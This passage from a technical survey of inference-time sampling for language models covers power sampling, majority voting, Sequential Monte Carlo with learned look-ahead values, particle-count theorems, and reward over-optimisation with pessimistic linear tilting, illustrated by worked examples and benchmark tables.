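The value of $\alpha$ hardly matters, which is evidence that the chain behaves like a greedy hill climber, accepting only improvements. A revision changes many tokens at once, so the log-likelihoods of the old and new text can differ by tens of units. If the unmodified base model proposes a new ending whose log-likelihood is lower by 20, the acceptance probability is $e^{-20}$ at $\alpha=2$ and $e^{-60}$ at $\alpha=4$, so the chain almost certainly rejects it in either case. Talwar and colleagues compared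 chains of 400 steps with a greedy hill climber and found that the chains stagnated at likely responses as $\alpha$ grew. Karan and Du had also found that accuracy stays nearly constant once $\alpha$ reaches 2, but they interpreted this as robustness.

The hill-climbing description fits Karan and Du's actual settings less well. When proposals come from the base model at temperature $1/\alpha$, the factors $\pi_0^\alpha$ in the target cancel against those in the proposal. The acceptance ratio that remains is

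$$\prod_t \frac{\sum_v \pi_0(v\mid y'_{1:t-1})^\alpha}{\sum_v \pi_0(v\mid y_{1:t-1})^\alpha},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $t$ over the regenerated positions. The chain then favours text along which the model is confident at each step, whether or not the text as a whole is likelier. Such a chain may stagnate as well, but not because it compares likelihoods directly.

Talwar and colleagues test the accuracy of Power-SMC, which maintains a population of partial responses, but not of the Markov chain, so their case against the chain rests on the diagnostic plots. They compare Power-SMC with a greedy rule that generates 16 responses in parallel at low temperature, keeps the four most likely every 64 tokens and copies them to get back to 16. On MATH500, Power-SMC scored 70.6% and the greedy rule 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, both scored 76.9% with its instruction-tuned version, and they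 scored 46.6% and 45.6% with Phi-3.5. On GPQA, the greedy rule scored two to three points lower than Power-SMC with the Qwen models and 1.5 points lower with Phi-3.5. But ordinary best-of-16, which chooses the response with the highest average log-likelihood per token, scored slightly higher than Power-SMC on GPQA with all three models. Together, these results are good evidence that selecting likely text explains most of Power-SMC's gain.

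An earlier comparison by Zhou and colleagues was more favorable to the chain. They gave best-of-N as many tokens as Entropy-Cut had generated, including rejected proposals, and selected responses by average log-likelihood. Across two models and three benchmarks, Entropy-Cut beat best-of-N from ordinary samples in all six settings and best-of-N from low-temperature samples in five. Selecting among independent samples by likelihood did not reproduce the chain's accuracy, though this doesn't show that the chain reaches its target.

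To test whether the power distribution is a good target, Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models directly towards it, which avoids the sampler's errors. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 35.1%. Phi gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses. A shorter text's likelihood is the product of fewer probabilities, so it tends to be higher, and the power distribution magnifies that advantage. Samplers that stop well before convergence avoid this collapse, so running them longer could make the answers worse.

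### When sharper sampling makes voting worse

Voting over samples, as QAlign does, can select the wrong answer when the samples come from power sampling. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows how. Suppose three different lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.15, and a single line with probability 0.25 leads to a wrong one. The rest of the probability is spread thinly. If we sample from the model itself, the correct answer wins the vote by 0.45 to 0.25. At $\alpha=4$ the weights become $3\times0.15^4\approx0.0015$ and $0.25^4\approx0.0039$, so the wrong answer wins. This happens because power sampling raises the probability of each response to the power $\alpha$ before the vote adds up the responses that share an answer.

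In one of their settings, power weighting raised the average probability of a correct response from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over its strongest competitor fell from 0.132 to $-0.072$. A fixed $\alpha$ also changes the response distribution far more for some questions than for others, because the spread of log-likelihoods varies across questions.

For the accuracy tests, Yang and colleagues drew eight base-model responses per question and weighted each by $\pi_0(y)^{3}$, which corresponds to $\alpha=4$. The weighting lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, on a set of olympiad-level problems with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. A single unweighted response from that model scored 21.5%, so the weighting probably moved probability away from correct responses in this case, which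 is a different failure from the one in the paper's title. With long responses and only eight samples, the most likely response can take almost all the weight, and the vote then simply selects that response. A Markov chain that explored the power distribution well might do better, though it would still face the problem in the four-path example.

To fix this, they weight each response by its likelihood rank within its question and stop increasing the weight near the top. This removed most of the large losses. The weighted vote beat an unweighted vote in five of the nine combinations, tied in one, and was at most a point worse in the other three.

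## Sequential Monte Carlo with learned look-ahead values

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), or particle filtering, grows many partial responses in parallel, whereas Markov-chain samplers work on one response at a time. As the responses grow, SMC replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones. It scores each partial response by its look-ahead value $V$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's completions of it. In practice, it uses a learned estimate $\hat V$. Power-SMC, from the comparison of power samplers, is one example of SMC.

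### Extend, weight, resample

The algorithm starts with $N$ empty responses, or particles. At each step it adds one token to every particle, drawing the token from a proposal distribution $q$, which can simply be the base model. It then gives each particle the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}{q(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}\cdot\frac{\hat V(y_{1:h})}{\hat V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The first factor corrects for the difference between $q$ and the base model, and equals 1 when they are the same. The second divides the new value by the old one, because the previous resampling step already used the old value. The algorithm then resamples by drawing $N$ particles from the current $N$, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. After the last token, where $\hat V$ is exactly $\exp(r/\beta)$, it returns one response, again drawn in proportion to weight.

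This run uses the three-response example with $\beta=1$, four particles, exact values, and proposals from the base model. The first token is either $s$, which leads to A, or $t$, which leads to B or C. The values are $V(s)=1$ and $V(t)=3.297$. All particles start from the same empty response, so we can set its value to 1.

| | Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Particle 3 | Particle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
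| First token | s | s | s | t |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.297 |
| Expected copies | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.09 |
| After resampling | s | s | t | t |
| Complete response | A | A | B | B |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Chance of being returned | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.226 |

If one of the two copies of $t$ had become C, its weight would have been $20.09/3.297=6.09$, and the algorithm would have returned it with probability 0.68, but the base model continues $t$ with C only one time in 30.

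Averaged over all possible runs, the algorithm returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.517, 0.438 and 0.045. The target probabilities are 0.414, 0.467 and 0.119. Soft best-of-4, which uses no look-ahead values, gave 0.526, 0.441 and 0.032. Exact look-ahead values help very little here because the base model still has to propose the good tokens, and in 24% of runs none of the four particles begins with $t$.

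The advantage appears with longer responses. For 32-letter strings with one of three letters forbidden, one would have to draw about 431,000 complete strings to find a valid one. SMC gives a particle weight zero as soon as it adds the forbidden letter, and replaces it with a copy of a valid particle. The run fails only if all $N$ particles draw the forbidden letter at the same step. With eight particles, it succeeds 99.5% of the time, after drawing 256 letters in total.

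### Two extremes

The proposal can use the values too. If $q$ chooses each token in proportion to $\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})$, the weight becomes

$$w=\frac{\sum_{v}\pi_0(v\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h-1},v)}{\hat V(y_{1:h-1})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The weight no longer depends on which token the algorithm drew, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no other proposal gives a smaller variance in the one-step weights. When the values are exact, the numerator equals the denominator and every weight is 1. This proposal is then the exact factorisation of $\pi^*$, so a single particle is enough and resampling serves no purpose.

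Suppose instead that partial responses give no information about the reward, so $\hat V=1$ for all of them. With base-model proposals, all weights are 1 until the last token, when they become $\exp(r/\beta)$. Resampling before then is pointless, and without it the algorithm is the same as soft best-of-N, known in statistics as importance weighting of full samples. Even with informative values, SMC without resampling reduces to importance weighting, because the intermediate values cancel in the product of a particle's weights. The values can then affect the result only through the proposal.

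### Learning the values

Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate the look-ahead values, which they call twists. At each length $h$, the estimate defines a distribution over partial responses, $\hat\pi_h\propto\pi_0(y_{1:h})\hat V(y_{1:h})$. With exact values it equals $\pi^*_h$, the distribution of the first $h$ tokens of a response from the target. Their method, contrastive twist learning, minimises the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_h\|\hat\pi_h)$ over all lengths. Gradient descent moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

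$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_h}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\hat V(y_{1:h})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_h}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\hat V(y_{1:h})\big].$$

The first term raises the values of prefixes that occur in target samples, and the second lowers the values of prefixes that are likely under the current estimate. In the example, an untrained network that gives $s$ and $t$ equal values would assign $t$ a probability of 0.30, while 0.586 of target samples begin with $t$. Training raises $\hat V(t)$ relative to $\hat V(s)$ until the probability of $t$ reaches 0.586, which happens when $\hat V(t)/\hat V(s)$ is 3.297. Training does not fix the overall scale of the values, but a constant factor at each length cancels in resampling.

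Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL because it heavily penalises giving too little probability to prefixes that are likely under the target. Resampling would wrongly discard these underweighted prefixes, and the sampler could not recover them.

The first term requires samples from the target distribution, which are what the method is trying to produce. When good responses are common enough, rejection sampling gives exact samples, and every prefix of an exact sample is a valid training example. Otherwise, the method generates responses using the current values and weights them by the true reward. Training can be slow at first because the network learns nothing from responses that the current sampler never produces.

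Other methods learn the same quantity differently. Soft Q-learning trains the network so that each value matches the average value one token later. SIXO trains a classifier to tell target prefixes from base-model prefixes. FUDGE trains one to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired property.

### Bounds on log Z as a test

Measuring how close a sampler comes to $\pi^*$ requires $Z$, which SMC estimates by multiplying together the average weight at each step. In the run above, the averages are 1.574 and 0.912, so the estimate is 1.436, while the true value is 1.689. If one particle had become C, the estimate would have been 3.51. The estimate's expected value is exactly $Z$ for any look-ahead values and any number of particles.

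By Jensen's inequality, the average log of an unbiased estimate of $Z$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound. They place one exact target sample among the particles, force at least one copy of it to survive every resampling, and average the log estimates from these runs.

The simplest case uses one particle, no look-ahead values, and proposals from the base model. At $\beta=1$, the lower bound is the base model's expected reward and the upper bound is the target's expected reward. In the example, these are 0.320 and 0.823, and the true $\log Z$ is 0.524. The gap between the bounds, 0.503, is the sum of the KL divergences between the base model and the target in the two directions. With more particles, the gap is an upper bound on the same sum with the distribution of SMC's returned response in place of the base model, so a small gap guarantees that the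 sampler is accurate.

The bounds can also be used to test fine-tuned models, because a model's regularised objective and $\log Z$ together determine its KL divergence from the target.

The main limitation is that the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target, which may be impossible to get when the tilt is strong. A wide gap between the bounds is also hard to interpret, because *Reject, Resample, Repeat* points out that they are guaranteed to be tight only when SMC is already accurate.

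### Early results on small models

The 2024 experiments by Zhao and colleagues are now mostly of historical interest because they used models that were small even then. In the first, a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters continued the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one, and importance weighting of base-model samples generally found none. SMC with learned values and base-model proposals eventually closed the gap between the bounds, and proposals that used the values closed it with orders of magnitude fewer particles. With those proposals, resampling made no visible difference.

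Further tests measured the KL between the target and a single draw from the value-guided proposal. They compared it with two ways of fine-tuning the model itself. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi^*)$, and DPG (distributional policy gradient) minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)$. The toxicity test now used the classifier's probability in place of a threshold. In the sentiment test, GPT-2 Medium wrote one-star reviews, and in the infilling test the TinyStories model wrote 15 tokens to lead into a given 10-token ending. Each cell gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi^*)$ and then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|q)$:

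| | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

Contrastive learning did best on reviews and was close to the best on toxic stories. On infilling, where one network had to handle 2,000 different endings, DPG came closest to the target, but every method remained far from it. Exact target samples are easy to get for infilling, because one can generate 25 tokens and treat the last 10 as the given ending. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when such samples exist and contrastive learning when they do not. These figures compare ways of learning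 a proposal without using particles, so they don't measure what SMC adds.

### How many particles are enough

Theory has long guaranteed that SMC converges as $N$ grows, but it gave little indication of how large $N$ must be for a language model. Two papers from early 2026 give explicit numbers.

The main theorem in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, from March, covers base-model proposals and depends on two quantities. One is token-level coverage, $C_{\mathrm{tok}}$, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token after any prefix. The other is the error in the values. At each length, the paper measures it by the $\chi^2$-divergence from $\pi^*_h$ to $\hat\pi_h$, which equals

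$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\hat V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h})}\right]\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{\hat V(y_{1:h})}\right]-1.$$

This is zero when the estimates are exact up to a constant factor. If it is at most $D$ at every length, and responses have $T$ tokens, then the total variation distance between SMC's output and $\pi^*$ is at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{tok}}\,(1+D)}{N}}.$$

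Taking $N=T^2C_{\mathrm{tok}}(1+D)/\delta^2$ is enough to guarantee a distance of $\delta$. This $N$ grows quadratically with length, whereas soft best-of-N can need exponentially many draws. Because the error measure is an average, a few badly wrong values on improbable prefixes have little effect. If rare, extreme errors make even the average infinite, another version of the theorem replaces $D$ with a cap on the error and adds the probability that the error exceeds the cap to the final distance.

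The theorem still requires 40 million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1 when $T=200$, $C_{\mathrm{tok}}=5$ and $D=1$. In the three-response example, where $C_{\mathrm{tok}}=6.09$, four particles come within 0.103 of the target, but the theorem requires about 2,300 to guarantee that distance. Using blocks of tokens as steps reduces $T$ but tends to raise $C_{\mathrm{tok}}$.

When the proposals come from the base model, the number of particles $N$ must grow with the string length $T$, even if the values are exact. The paper proves this with strings of fair random bits in which every 1 doubles the look-ahead value. Under the target, each bit is 1 with probability $2/3$, but SMC with four particles produces a 1 with probability 0.627. A string of 1,000 bits then has about 627 ones instead of 667, with a standard deviation of only 15, so the two distributions barely overlap. The bias arises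 because resampling divides each weight by the batch's total, which is larger in batches with many 1s, so each 1 in those batches counts for slightly less. The bias per bit shrinks like $1/N$, so $N$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$.

A modified algorithm avoids this. It fills each of the $N$ places at the next step by picking a current particle at random, extending it with a token from the base model, and accepting the result with probability $\hat V(y_{1:h})/(\eta\hat V(y_{1:h-1}))$, where $\eta$ is at least the largest factor by which $\hat V$ can increase in one step. If it rejects the result, it picks again. The distance from the target is at most $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_h\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the $\chi^2$-divergence at length $h$. This distance is zero when the values are exact, even with one particle. The expected computation is proportional to $NT\eta$.

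If $\hat V$ is within a fixed factor of $V$ on every prefix, one can also run ordinary SMC and restart it at random, more often when its estimate of $Z$ is low. The required $N$ then grows roughly linearly with $T$ and only logarithmically with $1/\delta$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an algorithm that builds a single response and sometimes deletes its latest token. However, its steps must run one after another, while SMC can extend all its particles in parallel.

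The paper also proves that when the values can be wrong by up to a constant factor, any method that chooses survivors without using later scores needs a number of particles that grows with the sequence length $T$. The lower bound is $\log T/(4\log\log T)$, which is still below 2 for a million tokens. This bound leaves open whether the quadratic growth in the main theorem is necessary.

### Errors that compound along the response

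*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, from February, measures the error one step at a time. Exact look-ahead values equal their own average one token later. The Bellman error is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $\hat V$ satisfies this to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ at every prefix. The paper also assumes that adding a token changes $\hat V$ by at most a factor of $\rho$, upwards or downwards. With base-model proposals, the sampler is then within $\delta$ of the target if

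$$N\ge\frac{\rho^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/T$, the factor containing it stays below $e^6\approx403$, so $N$ grows linearly with length and the total computation grows quadratically. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as responses get longer, the bound grows exponentially. The paper shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable, because any algorithm that can only sample tokens and query $\hat V$ takes time that grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ in the worst case. The two bounds have the same form, but for 1,000 tokens and an error of 1%, the exponential factor is about 760 in the lower bound and about $10^{26}$ in the upper one.

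The March result, which tolerates a constant error, is consistent with this because it measures error by comparing $\hat V$ with the true value, whereas the Bellman error compares $\hat V$ with the estimate one token later. Small Bellman errors can multiply along the response and leave $\hat V$ far from the true value. If $\varepsilon\le1/T$, however, working backwards from the end, where $\hat V$ is exact, shows that every estimate is within a factor of $e$ of the true value. The $\chi^2$-divergence is then at most 1.4, so the March theorem also applies.

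Which bound is better depends on the case. The February bound grows more slowly with $T$ and $1/\delta$, but its dependence on the sixth power of $\rho$ can make it very large. In the three-response example, it requires about 500,000 particles to guarantee a distance that four particles achieve. It also does not apply when values fall to zero, which rules out any reward that gives some responses zero probability, such as a check for a correct answer. The March theorem restricts only increases in the true value.

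The choice of proposal also affects the error. The February paper shows that one particle with value-guided proposals has a total variation error of at most $2T\varepsilon$. When the values are nearly exact, matching this with base-model proposals can take very many particles. But adding particles can bring SMC with base-model proposals arbitrarily close to the target, while more computation does not reduce the single particle's error without some further correction.

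### Tests of the theory

The February paper is purely theoretical. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* tests its theorem on a task where the exact values are known. The base distribution is a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering one prompt, and the target is the same model answering another. The tilt is the ratio of the probabilities under the two prompts, which can be computed for any prefix. To measure error, the tests compare the average log-probability of each token in SMC's output with that in true target samples.

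One test used the same story prompt for the base and the target, so the base model was already correct and the values could only make the samples worse. The researchers corrupted the values in 50 ways, each favouring a different style in the early tokens, such as a news article. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, SMC's error increased with the KL between $\pi^*_h$ and $\hat\pi_h$. Another test used exact values and 50 targets, and the error increased with the KL between the target and the base model, which served as a proxy for token-level coverage. Performance improved as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and SMC consistently beat best-of-N.

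These results support the choice of quantities in the bound more than the bound itself. The $\chi^2$-divergences in the experiments were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee for those experiments.

The mathematics experiments used a Qwen2.5 base model with about a billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored partial solutions. SMC with 32 particles, returning the highest-scoring final response, was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and the pattern was similar on two years of AIME, a harder competition. This comparison equalises the number of responses, but SMC also has to score partial solutions. The researchers then made the value estimates more or less extreme on ten MATH500 problems and returned a random final particle. Here even the trend did not hold, because a larger $\chi^2$-divergence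 often went with higher accuracy.

They suspect that extreme values remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones that the target would include. Losing those correct solutions makes the sampler a worse approximation to $\pi^*$, but this does not matter to someone who needs only one correct answer. As with power sampling, accuracy on mathematics is poor evidence that a sampler samples from its target distribution.

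### Resampling destroys diversity

The main practical weakness of SMC is that its particles become copies of one another. Even when all weights are equal, drawing 32 particles from 32 with replacement leaves out about 36% of them at each resampling step. Two particles have the same parent with probability $1/N$ at each step, and all $N$ typically share a single ancestor about $2N$ steps back. If a system with 32 particles resamples after every token of a 500-token response, its finished responses will typically differ only in about the last 60 tokens. Unequal weights speed up this loss of diversity.

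A single returned response may still follow $\pi^*$ closely, which is all that the theorems guarantee. But the final particles are not $N$ independent samples, so a majority vote among them can be little more informative than a single sample, and choosing the best of them effectively means choosing from fewer than $N$ candidates. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* mentions this as a known problem, although SMC still beat best-of-N in its mathematics tests. The modified algorithm with rejection has the same weakness even when the values are exact, because it also picks parents at random with replacement.

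Errors in early value estimates worsen the loss of diversity caused by resampling. If the estimates undervalue an unusual but correct opening, resampling may remove every particle that has it, and later steps can only extend the openings that remain. A Markov chain sampler can cut the response near the beginning and regenerate the rest.

A common precaution is to resample only when the weights have become uneven. Unevenness is usually measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. After the first token in the run above, it is 2.86 out of 4, so a system that resamples only below $N/2$ would have kept all four particles and their weights. In the toxic-story experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that resampling by this measure gave similar bounds to resampling at every step. Value-guided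 proposals also help by keeping the weights more even. One can also run several smaller populations separately, which keeps their results independent but leaves fewer particles in each.

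## Sampling when the reward model is wrong

Even a sampler that reaches its target exactly will return bad responses if the reward model scores them highly. Suppose C's score of 3 in the three-response example is a mistake and its true reward is 0, while the scores of A and B are correct. Only B is then worth returning, so a sampler's expected true reward is the probability that it returns B. For best-of-N this is $0.99^N-0.7^N$:

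| N | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 0.839 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 1.163 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 2.268 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |

Up to ten draws, extra sampling mostly replaces A with B. After that, it mostly replaces B with C, and the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the pattern well known by plotting reward against KL divergence from the base model for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

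Exact sampling from $\pi^*$ at $\beta=1$ has an expected true reward of 0.467 regardless of the amount of computation, because the tilt stays fixed, as it does in QAlign. But a fixed target can still be a poor one. The expected true reward under $\pi^*$ peaks at 0.475, near $\beta=0.84$, and falls to 0.010 at $\beta=0.25$. Best-of-10 has a much higher expected true reward than any of these targets because it uses only the order of the scores, so the amount by which C's score is inflated doesn't affect it.

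### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* asks how much true reward a sampler must lose when its reward model is imperfect. Write $g$ for the true reward and $r$ for the proxy, both between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The paper measures the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on base-model responses:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(r(y)-g(y))^2\big].$$

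In the example this is $0.01\times3^2=0.09$, so $\varepsilon=0.3$. A sampler's regret is the expected true reward of a comparison distribution minus the sampler's own. Best-of-10 has a regret of 0.124 compared with always returning B.

Coverage links the two quantities. Let $C(\pi)$ be the average coverage of a distribution $\pi$, which is the mean of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over responses from $\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

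$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]\big|\le\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The average error can therefore be small on base-model responses but large under a distribution that concentrates on rare ones. Always returning C has a coverage of 100, so the bound is $\sqrt{100\times0.09}=3$, exactly how much the score overstates C's true reward.

The paper also proves a bound in the other direction. Take any base model, any algorithm, and any coverage level $C$ between 16 and the largest that the base model allows. Then there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$, and a comparison distribution with coverage at most $C$ for which the algorithm's regret is at least

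$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

More computation cannot help, because the algorithm lacks information about the true reward. Suppose two responses each have base probability $1/C$ and the reward model scores everything 0. One of the two, the good response, has true reward $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, and every other response has true reward 0. The mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, and always returning the good response has coverage $C$. Since the scores are the same whichever of the two is good, any algorithm returns the good response at most half the time in at least one of the two cases, and its regret is then at least $\tfrac12\varepsilon\sqrt C$.

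This is a worst case over reward models with a given error, so a particular reward model may do less harm. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may be conservative and that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure. The example's comparison distribution has a coverage of only $1/0.29\approx3.45$, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### What best-of-N can promise

For best-of-N, the paper proves that once $N$ exceeds a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret is at most a constant times

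$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term reflects the risk that the $N$ draws contain nothing as good as the comparison distribution would return. It shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term grows with $N$, and it has the same form as the coverage bound, because best-of-N's cap of $N$ on the probability ratio also caps its coverage at $N$. The two terms balance at

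$$N\approx\left(\frac{R_{\max}\,C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3},$$

where the regret is of order $(R_{\max}\,C\,\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon))^{1/3}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving $\varepsilon$ justifies 1.6 times as many draws and divides the guaranteed regret by 1.6, whereas the general lower bound would allow it to halve.

A sharper analysis could not remove this gap. For every $N$ there is a problem in which best-of-N has regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ or more, up to logarithmic factors, even though the comparison distribution has small coverage. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, and ignoring constants, that is 0.01, ten times the general lower bound. In other problems, the regret grows like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, so drawing too many samples can also do harm. The best $N$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which vary between prompts and are unknown in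 practice.

Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the comparison distribution's worst-case coverage $C_{\max}$ is small. About $C_{\max}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ draws then give a regret of order $\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}$, which matches the general lower bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$ apart from the logarithm. In the example, with the unspecified constant set to 1, this rule gives $3.45\times\log 10\approx8$ draws, and best-of-8 has a true reward of 0.865, close to the peak. The theorem also covers mathematics problems with a single criterion of correctness, because worst-case and average coverage are equal for the base model restricted to correct answers.

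### A linear tilt in place of the exponential one

The coverage bound also suggests a better target. By that bound, the expected true reward of $\pi$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\sqrt{C(\pi)\varepsilon^2}$. One could maximise this pessimistic estimate directly if $\varepsilon$ were known. For any $\beta>0$, however,

$$\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}\le\frac{\beta}{2}C(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

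and the last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}C(\pi)$ therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward. Since average coverage is one plus the $\chi^2$-divergence from the base model, this objective replaces the KL penalty with a $\chi^2$ penalty. Its maximiser is

$$\pi_\chi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, and responses that score below $\lambda$ get probability zero.

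With $\beta=1$ in the example, $\lambda$ is the average score minus 1, or $-0.68$. The multipliers are 0.68 for A, 1.68 for B and 3.68 for C, which give them probabilities of 0.476, 0.487 and 0.037. The exponential tilt gives C a probability of 0.119. These figures follow the paper's convention, which puts a factor of one half in the $\chi^2$-divergence. Without that factor, the same tilt corresponds to $\beta=0.5$.

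Here is the expected true reward under each tilt, although equal values of $\beta$ do not mean equal strength, since they multiply different penalties:

| β | Exponential tilt | Linear tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.684 |
| 0.32 | 0.053 | 0.906 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.773 |
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The linear tilt reaches 0.906 at its best setting, more than best-of-N achieves at any $N$ and nearly twice the exponential tilt's maximum. It also fails when $\beta$ is too small, returning only C at $\beta=0.02$ and below.

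The argument that produced the objective also bounds the regret. Compared with any distribution of coverage $C$, the regret of $\pi_\chi$ is at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Choosing $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes this bound $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is eight times the lower bound. In the example, this gives $\beta=0.16$ and a true reward of 0.847. The actual regret is small, at 0.153, but the bound is 1.11, which is more than the maximum possible regret. The bound is useful for showing how regret scales with coverage and error, but much less useful for predicting the regret on one prompt.

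### InferenceTimePessimism

The paper's algorithm for sampling from $\pi_\chi$, InferenceTimePessimism, needs no training. It draws $N$ responses from the base model and sorts their scores to quickly find the $\lambda$ at which their average multiplier is 1. It then draws $N$ more responses and accepts each one with probability equal to its multiplier divided by $M=(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$, the largest multiplier any score could have. It returns the first accepted response, or one more draw from the base model if it rejects them all.

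With exact $\lambda$, this rejection step takes $M=3.68$ draws on average in the example at $\beta=1$, while the exponential tilt takes 11.9. In general, $M$ is at most $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, so a strong linear tilt remains practical in cases where an equally strong exponential tilt can require far too many draws.

The main theorem shows that the actual algorithm satisfies the same regret bound, up to constants, once $N$ exceeds roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ times a logarithm. With the best $\beta$, this requires $N$ of order $R_{\max}\sqrt C/\varepsilon$. The paper proves that the dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ is unavoidable, because any algorithm that only samples and scores responses can have a regret of order $1/N$ if it uses fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ of them. Tuned best-of-N needs fewer samples, about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, but has a weaker guarantee.

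The bound also holds for every larger $N$, a property the paper calls scaling-monotonic. The true reward can still fall as $N$ grows. According to a footnote, the algorithm may do better than its guarantee at first and then lose some of that advantage, but it can't fall below the guaranteed level. Soft best-of-N with a fixed $\beta$ also settles at a limit, the exponential tilt, but according to the paper this limit can miss the optimal regret whatever the value of $\beta$. The paper's algorithm still needs tuning, because choosing $\beta$ well requires some knowledge of $C$ and $\varepsilon$, but computation and caution are now separate settings.

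The experiments used up to 20,000 stored responses per prompt on the benchmarks GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice test MMLU. On GSM8K, with the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model OASST, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising.

A broader comparison used Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models, with best-of-N fixed at 8,192 draws. InferenceTimePessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations of benchmark and reward model. Where it was behind, its improvement over the base model was at most one percentage point smaller. But many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers chose its best $\beta$ but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N. They suspect the differences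 are small because every task has binary true rewards, and well-tuned best-of-N is already nearly optimal in that case. Proofs graded for quality might show a larger difference, but the paper doesn't test this.

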